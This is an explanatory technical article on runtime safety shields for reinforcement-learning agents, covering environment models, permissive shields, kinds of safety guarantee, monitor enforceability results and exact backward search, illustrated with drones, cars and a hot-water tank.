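# Runtime safety shields for learned agents: what they guarantee and where the guarantees stop

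## What a runtime shield is

A runtime shield is a component that checks each action a learned decision-maker chooses before the action takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an outcome the shield's designers have ruled out. Engineers use shields mainly with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour whatever earns the most. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and nothing in the method itself limits the harm they cause, either during training or afterwards.

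*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a delivery drone that must carry a parcel across a city without hitting anything. Suppose that flying east has usually worked well in training, and the drone now proposes to fly east with a building in the way. The shield looks up the drone's position on a map, calculates where the move and the wind together could carry it, and blocks the move because the drone could hit the building. The drone then flies another way or brakes.

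The *state* is the situation at one moment, in this example the drone's cell on a grid, and an *action* is a move the drone can make from there. The *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the drone observes. The *specification* states formally which behaviour the designers forbid or require, for instance that the drone never enters a cell with a building in it. To check an action against the specification, the shield needs an *environment model*, an explicit description of the states, the actions and their possible outcomes. The *fallback* is the action or controller that takes over when the shield blocks the policy's action, such as another move or a fixed manoeuvre like landing.

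### Two forms of environment model

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the drone example, the wind blows from the southwest. From cell 4A, the action "north" takes the drone to cell 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes it diagonally into 5B, which is part of a building.

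A two-player game leaves out the probabilities. The agent picks an action, and then the environment picks the outcome, as an opponent would. If the drone moves north from 4A, the environment may choose 5B, so a shield based on the game must treat 5B as the outcome. The same is true of "east", the only other move in this fragment of the model. Intervening in 4A is therefore too late, and the shield must keep the drone from getting there. The game suits cases where nobody has the data to estimate $p$, or where another party may be hostile. It supports guarantees without exceptions, whereas the MDP supports guarantees up to a stated probability.

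Neither form has to describe the whole city. Designers can leave out temperature and the delivery address because they don't affect collisions. Such omissions often make it possible to compute a shield even when the best policy is far too hard to compute exactly. A shield can keep the drone out of every state that the model marks as a collision, but it can't protect against hazards the designers left out by mistake, such as a camera failing to recognise a building.

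### Why blocking everything is not enough

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) sets two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that the shielded system satisfies the specification, even where the unshielded one would have violated it. Minimum interference means that the shield changes an output only when it must, and then as little as possible.

One example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. A controller too complicated to verify sets each light to red or green. The designers want to guarantee only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A shield that keeps both lights permanently red would satisfy these rules, but it would also stop all traffic. Shields are therefore required to interfere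 with the controller as little as possible, which rules out such solutions.

For the rules about double green and emergency vehicles, a shield that meets both demands is tiny. Write $h$ and $f$ for the controller's proposals for the highway and the farm road (1 for green, 0 for red), and $p$ for the emergency signal. The shield outputs

$$h' = \neg p \wedge h, \qquad f' = \neg p \wedge \neg h \wedge f.$$

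The shield allows a proposed green light for the highway unless an emergency vehicle is coming. It allows one for the farm road unless an emergency vehicle is coming or green is also proposed for the highway. Giving the highway priority is an arbitrary choice. Every harmless proposal passes through unchanged. For the rule about changing over, a formula over the current inputs is not enough, because whether a proposal is acceptable also depends on the previous setting of the lights. The shield therefore needs a small automaton to keep track of that setting.

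A shield that blocks no action it could safely allow is *permissive*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines this property precisely and proves that the shields it constructs have it. Such a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, the action would leave a positive probability of a violation no matter what the policy did next. Permissiveness therefore depends on the model. A crude model is consistent with many environments besides the real one, so a shield that is permissive by this definition may still block many harmless actions.

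Refusing an action can also be unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider a hot-water tank that has an inflow valve and must neither overflow nor run dry. If the shield never lets the valve open, the tank may run dry. They therefore require a correct shield to leave at least one action available at every step.

### Hand-written rules and computed shields

The same tank shows how a computed shield differs from a rule an engineer writes by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The obvious handwritten rule, shutting the valve when the tank is nearly full, fails if the valve has only just opened, because the valve cannot close yet.

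The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute does not let the valve open at any level above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, so opening at 93 leads at worst to 99, while opening at 94 could fill the tank. The designers supplied only the specification and the flow rates, and a search through a game with 602 states produced the threshold. A careful engineer would have found it by hand, but hand calculation becomes impractical with more rules and components. Even a correct hand-written rule does not come with a proof that its author has considered every case.

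The computation mainly adds the ability to anticipate violations. Many older methods for enforcing rules at run time use only the sequence of events so far and step in when the next event would break the specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that this can be too late for a learning agent in a physical environment. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before anything abnormal has happened.

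### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield, also called a pre-shield or action mask, gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if necessary.

The mask has a compact form, which *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) sets out. Let $\mathcal{S}(s,a)$ be 1 if the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability with which the policy picks $a$. The shielded policy is

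$$\pi_{\mathcal{S}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,\mathcal{S}(s,a')},$$

with a default policy as the fallback where the shield allows nothing. If the drone's policy gives east 0.7, north 0.2 and west 0.1, and the shield blocks east, then north gets two thirds and west one third.

Masking is simpler for learning because an MDP without its unsafe actions is still an MDP. An algorithm that converges on the original MDP therefore also converges on the masked one, provided the shield does not change over time. Several standard algorithms accept a mask as an extra input, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes a shield and gives it to the agent as a mask at every training step. Masking is harder with continuous actions, such as steering angles, because they cannot be listed one by one. According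 to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, no efficient general method exists for masking when the set of safe actions has a complicated shape.

Correcting the action after the policy proposes it works almost anywhere, including on a finished policy that no longer learns. During training, the designer must also decide which action to credit with the reward. If the policy proposed east but the drone flew north, the reward could be recorded for either action. Könighofer and colleagues advise recording it for the action that the drone carried out, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice. In the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, recording the executed action helped when the shield projected the proposal onto a nearby safe action but hurt when it substituted a different one, possibly because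 the policy would hardly ever have picked the substitute. The best method overall was to record the original proposal and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield had changed the action.

In one of the grid worlds where Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot, penalizing it for actions the shield corrected led to a worse route. The only agent to find the best path there received no penalties and ranked three actions for the shield, which took the first safe one. The best way to handle corrections in training seems to depend on the task and on how much the corrected actions differ from the proposed ones.

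Shields often speed up learning because the agent spends no time on disastrous actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which a drone had to avoid another that was trying to ram it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to dodge and earned a similar reward to the shielded one, but only after many collisions. The shielded agent had no collisions and converged much faster. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. Their shield made no difference to the score in the Atari game Seaquest.

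A strict shield can still reduce performance. A drone in a windy grid that had to avoid all risk within the next 20 steps flew the long way round a building and earned a lower reward than drones whose shields tolerated a few per cent risk. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a sufficiently permissive shield (control engineers say "safety filter") does not lower the performance the policy eventually reaches, though the theorem does not cover how quickly it gets there.

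All of this assumes that the shield stays on. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports experiments that removed the shield after training. Policies trained with the shield then performed clearly worse, and committed more violations, than policies trained without one. This is unsurprising, since a shielded policy has little opportunity to learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks. A good safety record behind a shield is therefore little evidence that the policy itself is safe.

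### Other ways to make a learned policy safer

The simplest alternative to a shield is to subtract reward for every violation. The agent must then commit violations to learn from them, and the finished policy has an incentive to avoid them but no guarantee that it will. Large penalties can also make the agent worse at its task. In another of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, an unshielded agent heavily penalized for unsafe actions never reached the reward that the other agents did. Relying on the ordinary reward for safety is no better. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports an unshielded agent that converged to a reasonable reward in a world with lava but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

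Constrained training scores unsafe behavior separately from reward and requires the policy to keep that score below a limit. This is tidier than a penalty because nobody has to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. But the limit usually applies to an average, and the agent still has to learn from experience which actions are unsafe, so the method alone doesn't guarantee safety during training.

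A shield treats the policy as a black box and, if necessary, as an adversary. The alternative is to prove that the network itself never proposes a dangerous action, but such a proof applies only to one particular network. Retraining voids it, and during training there is no fixed network to prove anything about. Bloem and colleagues saw the shield's independence from the policy as an advantage for certification, because an inspector has to examine only the small shield, or the program that generates shields, and not the large system behind it.

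Learned classifiers are the easiest to confuse with shields because they can occupy the same place in a system. A second neural network screens the first one's outputs or flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such detectors can catch a lot, but they offer no strict guarantee and, according to the 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues, not even a probabilistic one. Like testing, they can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. The word "shield" is also used loosely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts a module as a shield whether it was built formally or empirically, and in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* the agent learns its shield from its own accidents. A shield learned this way may block good actions or allow bad ones. Proving safety requires an explicit environment model, a formal specification and a computation that never underestimates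 the danger.

### Origins

The idea of a shield is older than deep learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied systems such as factory lines that move from one event to the next. A supervisor watches the events and can act only by disabling some of them. For example, it can stop a machine from starting but not from breaking down. Like a shield, the supervisor must enforce the specification while leaving the system as much freedom as possible, because disabling every event it can would often satisfy the specification trivially (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*).

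Bloem and colleagues brought the word "shield" and the idea of minimal correction to digital hardware in 2015. Earlier enforcers could halt a program or delay its actions until those actions proved harmless. A circuit must produce an output every clock cycle, so the 2015 shield corrects errors immediately, without knowing future inputs.

Alshiekh and colleagues then replaced the circuit with a learning agent and added the environment model that lets the shield plan ahead. At about the same time, Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method for continuous motion that uses a theorem prover instead of the game. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. They consider this unavoidable wherever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

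## What a guarantee says, and what it leaves out

Every guarantee depends first on the environment model that someone has to supply. Stating the guarantee exactly takes three more terms. An *unsafe state* violates the specification, as when the drone is in a building's cell. A *doomed state*, such as cell 4A in the windy city, does not violate it yet, but the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.

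Suppose that:

- the environment only ever does what the model allows,
- the shield always has the correct current state, and
- the start state lies in the winning region.

Then, for every policy, the shielded system satisfies the specification.

The proof uses the winning region $W$ and the set $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ of states that, according to the model, could follow action $a$ in state $s$. Every state $s$ in $W$ has at least one action with $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. Otherwise every action could lead to a doomed or unsafe state, and $s$ itself would be doomed. The shield allows exactly the actions with this property, so a system that is in $W$ at one step is still in $W$ at the next. Since the system starts in $W$, it always stays there, and $W$ contains no unsafe states.

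The proof doesn't refer to the policy, so it holds without anyone understanding the network, even if someone built the network to cause crashes. The proof depends on the three conditions, and each can fail separately. A gust stronger than any in the model breaks the first, and a faulty position sensor breaks the second. The third fails if the drone takes off from a cell outside the winning region, where no shield can enforce the specification as written. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing the specification then, if possible. If the system leaves the winning region during operation, the fallback can still brake, land or take the least risky action, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

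The guarantee also depends on every action passing through the shield, which is easy to forget. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) explains that a monitor watching a computer program must receive every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor can enforce the rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". A shield for an agent that uses software tools may have to cover many more ways of acting than a shield for a drone, which has only a few motors.

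### Four kinds of guarantee

The statement above is an *absolute guarantee* that, within the environment model, the system never reaches an unsafe state. It has no time limit and no exceptions, but it gives a one-in-a-billion event the same weight as a likely one. The winning region may be empty if the model allows a sensor to fail at any moment, but the shield doesn't protect against sensor failures if the designers leave them out.

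A *probabilistic guarantee* avoids this dilemma by using an MDP. Within the model, the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the next $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$. The time limit is necessary because small risks accumulate. If each step carries a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 steps is about 63%, and over unlimited time it is 100%. Designers can set $h$ to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. The guarantee still allows an accident within those $h$ steps with probability up to $\varepsilon$, and the system may be in a doomed state when they end. The bound also depends on the model's probabilities, so a drone that meets twice as many gusts as the model predicts may run roughly twice the risk.

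Some shields examine only a fixed number of future steps, their *lookahead*. A shield with a lookahead of $k$ allows an action if, whatever the environment does, the agent could still avoid unsafe states for $k$ steps. This saves computation but misses disasters that are already inevitable and more than $k$ steps away. Suppose the shield for the hot-water tank, whose valve must stay open for three seconds, looked only two seconds ahead. With 94 litres in the tank and up to 2 more flowing in each second, it would calculate a maximum of 98 and let the valve open. A second later the tank may hold 96 litres. The shield now detects that the tank could reach its limit of 100 within two seconds, but the valve cannot close in time. Three seconds of lookahead would have prevented this. In general, a lookahead guarantee is as strong as an absolute one only if the lookahead exceeds the longest time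 an agent can delay a disaster it can no longer avoid.

A *statistical guarantee* comes from sampled data and holds with a stated confidence. If a shielded drone completes $n$ independent test flights without a crash, its designers can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that the probability of a crash per flight is at most $\varepsilon$, where $(1-\varepsilon)^n = \delta$. For 300 flights and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 1%. This bound can be wrong if the sample was lucky, since a drone that crashes on slightly more than 1% of flights still has almost a 5% chance of passing the test. The test flights must also resemble the later ones, and the result covers only the policy used in them. If the designers instead use their data to estimate the environment model, the guarantee can again cover every policy, though still only with the stated confidence.

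### How tolerated risks add up

A shield has to evaluate one action at a time, whereas a probabilistic guarantee covers a whole period. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example. At each of four steps, an agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next step. The specification limits the probability of disaster over the four steps to 0.1. A policy that takes B at most once satisfies this limit.

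The natural rule for a shield is to allow an action if the lowest risk the agent could achieve afterwards is within the limit. For B, this minimum is

$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 0.1,$$

because an agent that survives B can take A from then on. The shield therefore allows B at the first step. It also allows B at the second, third and fourth, because the calculation is the same each time. Taking B twice brings the total risk to 19%, three times to 27.1%, and four times to

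$$1 - 0.9^4 = 34.4\%,$$

more than three times the limit. The shield counts only future risk, so a gamble that has already succeeded no longer matters. It also calculates as if the agent will be careful from now on, although nothing forces the agent to be.

The shield's designers could accept this rule because it is easy to compute and leaves the agent free to take any action from which it could still recover. However, the shielded policy may violate the specification.

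They could instead allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. The total risk then stays within 10% for every policy. But such shields are hard to compute, and they tend to be conservative because they restrict the agent for risks it has already taken and survived. Two drones in the same cell, with the same wind and distance to go, could face different restrictions because one had flown close to a wall ten minutes earlier.

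The last possibility is to ban B altogether, which works well in this example because A is always available. But where every available action carries some risk, such a ban can block them all, even though some policy meets the specification. Dividing the permitted risk equally among the steps can have the same effect. Here each of the four steps would get 2.5%, which is too little for B.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adopts the first rule, which loses part of the absolute guarantee's appeal. Whatever the policy, after each action the shield allows, the agent can still continue in a way that keeps the risk over the next $h$ steps within $\varepsilon$, but whether it does so depends on the policy. A designer who needs a firm limit on the total risk must also track the risk already taken or analyse the policy.

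The same article tests the rule on the delivery drone. In each cell of a grid, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone downwind. The shields use a period of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, which passed very close to the buildings and carried a fairly high risk of hitting one. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of 0, it took the long detour described earlier. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. With the two nonzero thresholds, the drone also learned faster and earned higher rewards than it did without a shield.

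In a finite model, a minimum risk of zero over 20 steps means that the drone can rule out a crash for those 20 steps, so the zero-risk shield is a shield with a fixed lookahead. The other two thresholds do not limit the risk of a whole flight. In a chain of 20 steps like the one above, with a 5% risk for each gamble, a policy that always gambled would have a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of disaster. Collisions reduced the drones' reward, so training presumably helped limit collisions by discouraging such gambles. The simulation used the same wind as the shields' model, so the experiment did not test how well the shields would work if the wind estimate were wrong.

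### Which requirements a monitor can enforce

All these guarantees concern *safety properties*, which are requirements that something must never happen. Every violation shows after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Never hit a building" is a safety property, and so is "answer every request within five time units", because a single late answer violates it.

"The drone eventually reaches its destination", by contrast, is a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite history has some continuation that satisfies it. However long the drone has been circling, it might still arrive, so no finite record of its flight proves a violation. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the drone must arrive within 30 minutes and hasn't, the record of those 30 minutes proves the violation. Many practical requirements combine the two kinds. For example,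 a warehouse robot must never drop the parcel and must eventually deliver it.

Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties if they work by observing a program step by step and terminating it when it is about to break a rule. This result follows from three restrictions taken together. First, the monitor sees a single run, so it cannot enforce rules that compare different runs, such as a ban on revealing a secret. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different. Second, the monitor cannot predict what the program will do. It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the program might stop first. Third, if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

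There are also safety properties that terminating the program cannot enforce. One example is a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because the clock keeps running after the program stops. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, termination does enforce it, since a terminated program takes no more steps.

A shield in the physical world can't stop time from passing. While a drone hovers, for example, the wind keeps blowing. The shield therefore uses a model of the environment to intervene while a safe action is still available. Schneider's theorem doesn't cover mechanisms that use such a model. He noted that information about possible future runs makes an enforcement mechanism more powerful, but he left open how much.

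Schneider also considered monitors that replace a forbidden step instead of terminating the program, and judged that the difference did not matter. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) showed that it can matter a great deal. An edit automaton can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It must meet two requirements similar to those on a shield: its output must always satisfy the rule, and a run that already satisfies the rule must keep its meaning.

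One of their examples is a rule that users must log in with authentication. Some users log in first without it and then with it, which is legal because it has the same effect as a single authenticated login. A monitor that can only terminate the program has no good response to the unauthenticated login. If it allows the login, an authenticated one may never follow, and if it terminates the program, it may cut off a legal run. A monitor that can suppress actions drops the unauthenticated login and waits, which prevents an illegal login without stopping users who authenticate afterward.

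That analysis assumed that every run ends. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extended it to programs that may run forever, and described a class of rules for which they can construct an edit automaton. Roughly, an endless run obeys such a rule if it keeps returning to a point where the rule is satisfied. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

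The extra power depends on being able to delay or drop actions without changing what a legal run means. Ligatti and colleagues also examined monitors that must pass on each action of a legal run before receiving the next. If the program can perform any actions in any order, these monitors enforce exactly the safety properties, even when they can edit actions freely. A shield on a drone faces much the same limit, because it cannot delay a steering command until it knows whether the command was justified.

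Knowing in advance which runs are possible further widens the range of policies a monitor can enforce, even if it must work without delay. Suppose a program must not exit with files open, and a preprocessor has added instructions that close them at every exit. A monitor can then safely let the program open a file, because the program is certain to close it. An environment model provides similar knowledge about the consequences of a shield's actions.

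### Requirements that something eventually happens

The simplest way to enforce a liveness property is to keep the agent out of states from which it can no longer succeed. For instance, a shield can stop the drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination. If the agent also keeps trying every allowed action from time to time, as many learning algorithms do, it will eventually arrive. But this guarantee covers only policies that keep exploring. For other policies, the shield itself has to push the agent towards the goal, and it is hard to decide when. If the shield intervenes too early, it overrides a policy that would have reached the goal on its own.

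*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents shields that gradually increase their influence on the agent. They cover all $\omega$-regular properties, which are the requirements on endless runs that a finite automaton can express, including "visit the charging station again and again" and "eventually stop using this road". Before the agent starts, an algorithm computes three sets of constraints. The first lists actions the agent must never take, and the shield sets their probability to zero. The second lists actions it may take only finitely often, and the shield lowers an action's probability each time the agent takes it. The third consists of groups of helpful actions. If the agent keeps returning to states where it could take an action from a group, it must keep taking actions from that group.

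For each helpful group, the shield counts the opportunities the agent has missed since it last took an action from the group. If the policy gives a helpful action the probability $\mu(a)$ and the count is $n$, the shield changes the action's weight to

$$\mu(a) + \gamma n,$$

where the enforcement parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. The shield then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, sets any that are no greater than a threshold $\theta$ to zero, and rescales again.

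Suppose the policy moves towards the charging station with probability 0.1 and takes another action with probability 0.9, and that $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.05$. After two missed opportunities, the helpful action has weight 1.1 out of a total of 2, so its probability is 55%. After 34, the other action's probability is $0.9/18 = 0.05$, which equals $\theta$, so the shield removes it and the agent must move towards the station. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this would take 170 missed opportunities. Operators can change $\gamma$ while the system is running, for example by raising it when the battery is low.

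Anand and colleagues prove that every run of the shielded system satisfies the requirement if the shield treats chance as an opponent. If it treats chance as random, the requirement holds with probability one. Both results assume a known, finite graph of states and possible transitions, though the probabilities can remain unknown. The agent must start in a state from which it can satisfy the whole requirement. The policy must also give every action some probability, which designers can ensure by adding a little randomness. If operators add new goals during a run, the agent must be able to achieve them from its state at that moment. Roboticists often assume it can, because most robots can retrace their path, but a drone that flies back does not recover the battery charge it has used.

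An "eventually" guarantee can be weak in practice because it sets no deadline. If an agent can always get from any state to any other, a policy that gives every action some small probability will visit the charging station again and again with probability one, even without a shield, but the visits may be extremely rare. The shield's practical benefit therefore depends on how often the agent does what is required. In the conference version of *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured this in 383 randomly generated grid worlds, running each for 100,000 steps. A larger $\gamma$ led to more visits to the required area and a lower average reward, and the trade-off was steeper where the required area was far from the rewards. Simply making the policy more random never raised visits above a very low level.

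They also tried the method on a simulated lunar lander, for which they could not compute a provably correct shield. The lander moves continuously, and its state takes eight numbers to describe. Their shield used only the lander's position on a 60-by-60 grid and assumed that each control action moves it by exactly one cell, which is far from true. The policy had learned to land without crashing but not to aim for the landing pad, whose position varied. In 200 runs it landed on the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield. A shield that only prohibited leaving the area or landing off the pad raised this to 31%, and the shield that also steered towards the pad raised it to 87%. Because the grid misrepresents how the lander moves, the theorem does not apply to this shield. The 87% was measured in simulation, and there is no proven limit on how often the lander would miss the pad under other conditions.

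## How exact search finds the safe actions

A car is driving towards a wall, with $d$ free cells in between. At each step the policy brakes, holds speed or accelerates, which changes the car's speed $v$ by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. It cannot reverse. It may stop right in front of the wall, at $d = 0$, but it crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells left.

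Suppose the car is 9 cells from the wall at speed 3 and the policy proposes to accelerate. The car would move 4 cells, which would leave it 5 cells from the wall at speed 4, and it could no longer avoid a crash. Even if it braked at every step, it would move 3 cells, then 2, and then hit the wall on the third step because it would have to move 1 more cell with none left. A rule that checks only the next step would allow the acceleration, but a shield must block it.

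For this car, a simple formula separates safe states from doomed ones. A car that brakes at every step from speed $v$ covers

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells before it stops, and no other way of driving needs less room. A state is therefore safe exactly when $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. At speed 4 the car needs 6 cells, and the acceleration leaves it only 5. Holding speed 3 leaves 6 cells where the car needs 3, and braking leaves 7 where it needs 1, so the shield allows both.

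If the car had started 10 cells away, accelerating would have been safe because it would have left exactly the 6 cells needed to stop. A permissive shield lets the policy get this close to the limit, but it would then have blocked every action except braking until the car stopped against the wall.

Few environments have such a formula. *Exact search* finds the safe actions without one, by checking all relevant outcomes instead of sampling or estimating them. It can work backwards from the unsafe states before the agent starts, or forwards from the agent's current state while the agent runs.

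### Working backwards from the crash

The backward algorithm builds a set $D$ of unsafe and doomed states:

1. Start with all the unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can respond in a way that leads into $D$.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The states left outside $D$ form the winning region.

In the car's model, each action has only one outcome, so step 2 adds a state when all the car's actions lead into $D$. Distances from 0 to 9 cells and speeds from 0 to 4 give 50 states, plus the crash itself. The first round adds the six states in which even braking causes an immediate crash, such as speed 3 with 1 cell left. The second round adds three states from which braking leads to one of those six, and the third adds only speed 4 with 5 cells left. The fourth round adds no states, so the algorithm stops. The table gives the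 round in which each doomed state joins $D$.

| Speed | 0 cells | 1 cell | 2 cells | 3 cells | 4 cells | 5 cells | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 0 or 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The algorithm finds the same ten doomed states that the formula predicts, without using the formula. The number of the round in which the algorithm finds that a state is doomed is also the number of steps from that state to the crash if the car delays the crash as long as possible. The shield is a list of allowed actions for each of the 40 safe states, and using it takes one lookup per step.

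*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same algorithm to its delivery drone example. The first round marks cells such as 4A, and the next two rounds add cells from which the wind can force a collision in two or three steps.

For each state, the algorithm keeps count of the actions that still avoid $D$. When a state joins $D$, the algorithm traces the transitions that lead to it and crosses off the actions they belong to. A state whose count falls to zero also joins $D$. The algorithm examines each transition at most once, so its running time is proportional to the total number of states and transitions in the graph. The obstacle in practice is the number of states, which can be enormous.

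### Why the result protects any policy

A state that the algorithm never added to $D$ has at least one action with no outcome in $D$, because otherwise the algorithm would have added it. By the earlier proof, a shield that allows only such actions therefore keeps the system outside $D$ forever, whatever the policy proposes.

This shows that the shield is safe. It is also no stricter than necessary. In a state added to $D$ in the first round, the environment can respond to every action with an immediate violation. In a state added in a later round $n$, it can respond to every action by moving to a state from an earlier round, so it can force a violation within $n$ steps. No shield can guarantee safety from any state in $D$, so every correct shield must block the actions that might lead to one, and this shield blocks no others.

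Game theorists call the result the maximally permissive winning strategy. Always braking is also a winning strategy for the car, but not a maximally permissive one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes a formal treatment of shields, notes that the original work on shields already used this construction.

### Adding an opponent, then chance

Now suppose the road is wet and a moving car may slide one cell further than its speed. The algorithm stays the same, but in step 2 the environment can now choose whether the car slides. The car needs 5 cells instead of 3 to stop safely from speed 3, and 9 instead of 6 from speed 4. With 9 cells left at speed 3, the shield still allows the car to hold its speed, because even after a slide it has the 5 cells it needs. The shield still blocks accelerating, now by a wider margin.

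Treating the environment as an opponent makes the shield too restrictive if the brakes can fail. The opponent could make them fail every time, in which case any moving car would crash. The winning region then contains only states in which the car is stationary, so the shield never lets the car start.

A designer who can estimate how often the brakes fail can use an MDP instead. The computation again works backwards, but it passes on probabilities instead of marking states. Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. Otherwise $x_0(s) = 0$ and

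$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s').$$

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computing the exact risk values takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and $h$. If this requires too much computation, upper bounds can be used instead, because they never understate the risk.

Suppose each attempt to brake has a 1% chance of failing and leaving the car's speed unchanged. If the car holds speed 3 with 9 cells left and then drives as carefully as possible, its risk of crashing is 0.04%. If it accelerates instead, the risk is 100%. If it accelerates with 10 cells left, it must then brake successfully four times in a row, so the risk is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 3.9%. A shield that limits the risk to 1% therefore blocks this last acceleration, which would be safe with perfect brakes.

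### From written rules to a game

Designers often begin with rules instead of a list of unsafe states, and some rules depend on the past. Suppose the car's brakes overheat if it uses them three times in a row. Whether braking is allowed then depends on the car's last two actions as well as its distance and speed.

Alshiekh and colleagues start from rules written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as $\mathbf{G}$, "at every step from now on", and $\mathbf{X}$, "at the next step". If $b$ stands for braking, the rule about the brakes is

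$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(b \wedge \mathbf{X}b \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}b).$$

Standard methods translate a safety rule in this notation into a *safety automaton*, a machine that reads the events one by one and enters an error state once they have broken the rule. For the brakes, the automaton counts how many times in a row the car has just braked. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 are fine, but braking a third time in a row leads to the error state.

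The backward algorithm then runs on combinations of distance, speed and count, which raises the number of combinations from 50 to 150. With cool brakes, a car at speed 4 now needs 8 cells to stop instead of 6. It can brake twice, moving 3 cells and then 2, but must then hold its speed for a step, moving 2 more. Only then can it brake to 1 and to 0. A shield that ignored the count would let the car reach speed 4 with only 7 cells left, where it could stop in time only by overheating its brakes.

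A second automaton describes the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to accept every sequence of actions and observations that the real environment can produce, but it may also accept sequences that never occur. Such a model is called a *sound abstraction*, and it never omits a dangerous behaviour. For their hot-water tank, the automaton records only how fast the level can rise with the valve open and fall with it closed. The designers don't need to understand the heater or its energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn about.

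The two automata form a game. Each turn, the environment chooses an observation, the agent chooses an action, and both automata move to their next states. The agent loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state while everything observed still fits the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the agent wins immediately. Without this rule, the environment could win by doing impossible things, and the algorithm would wrongly mark many states as doomed.

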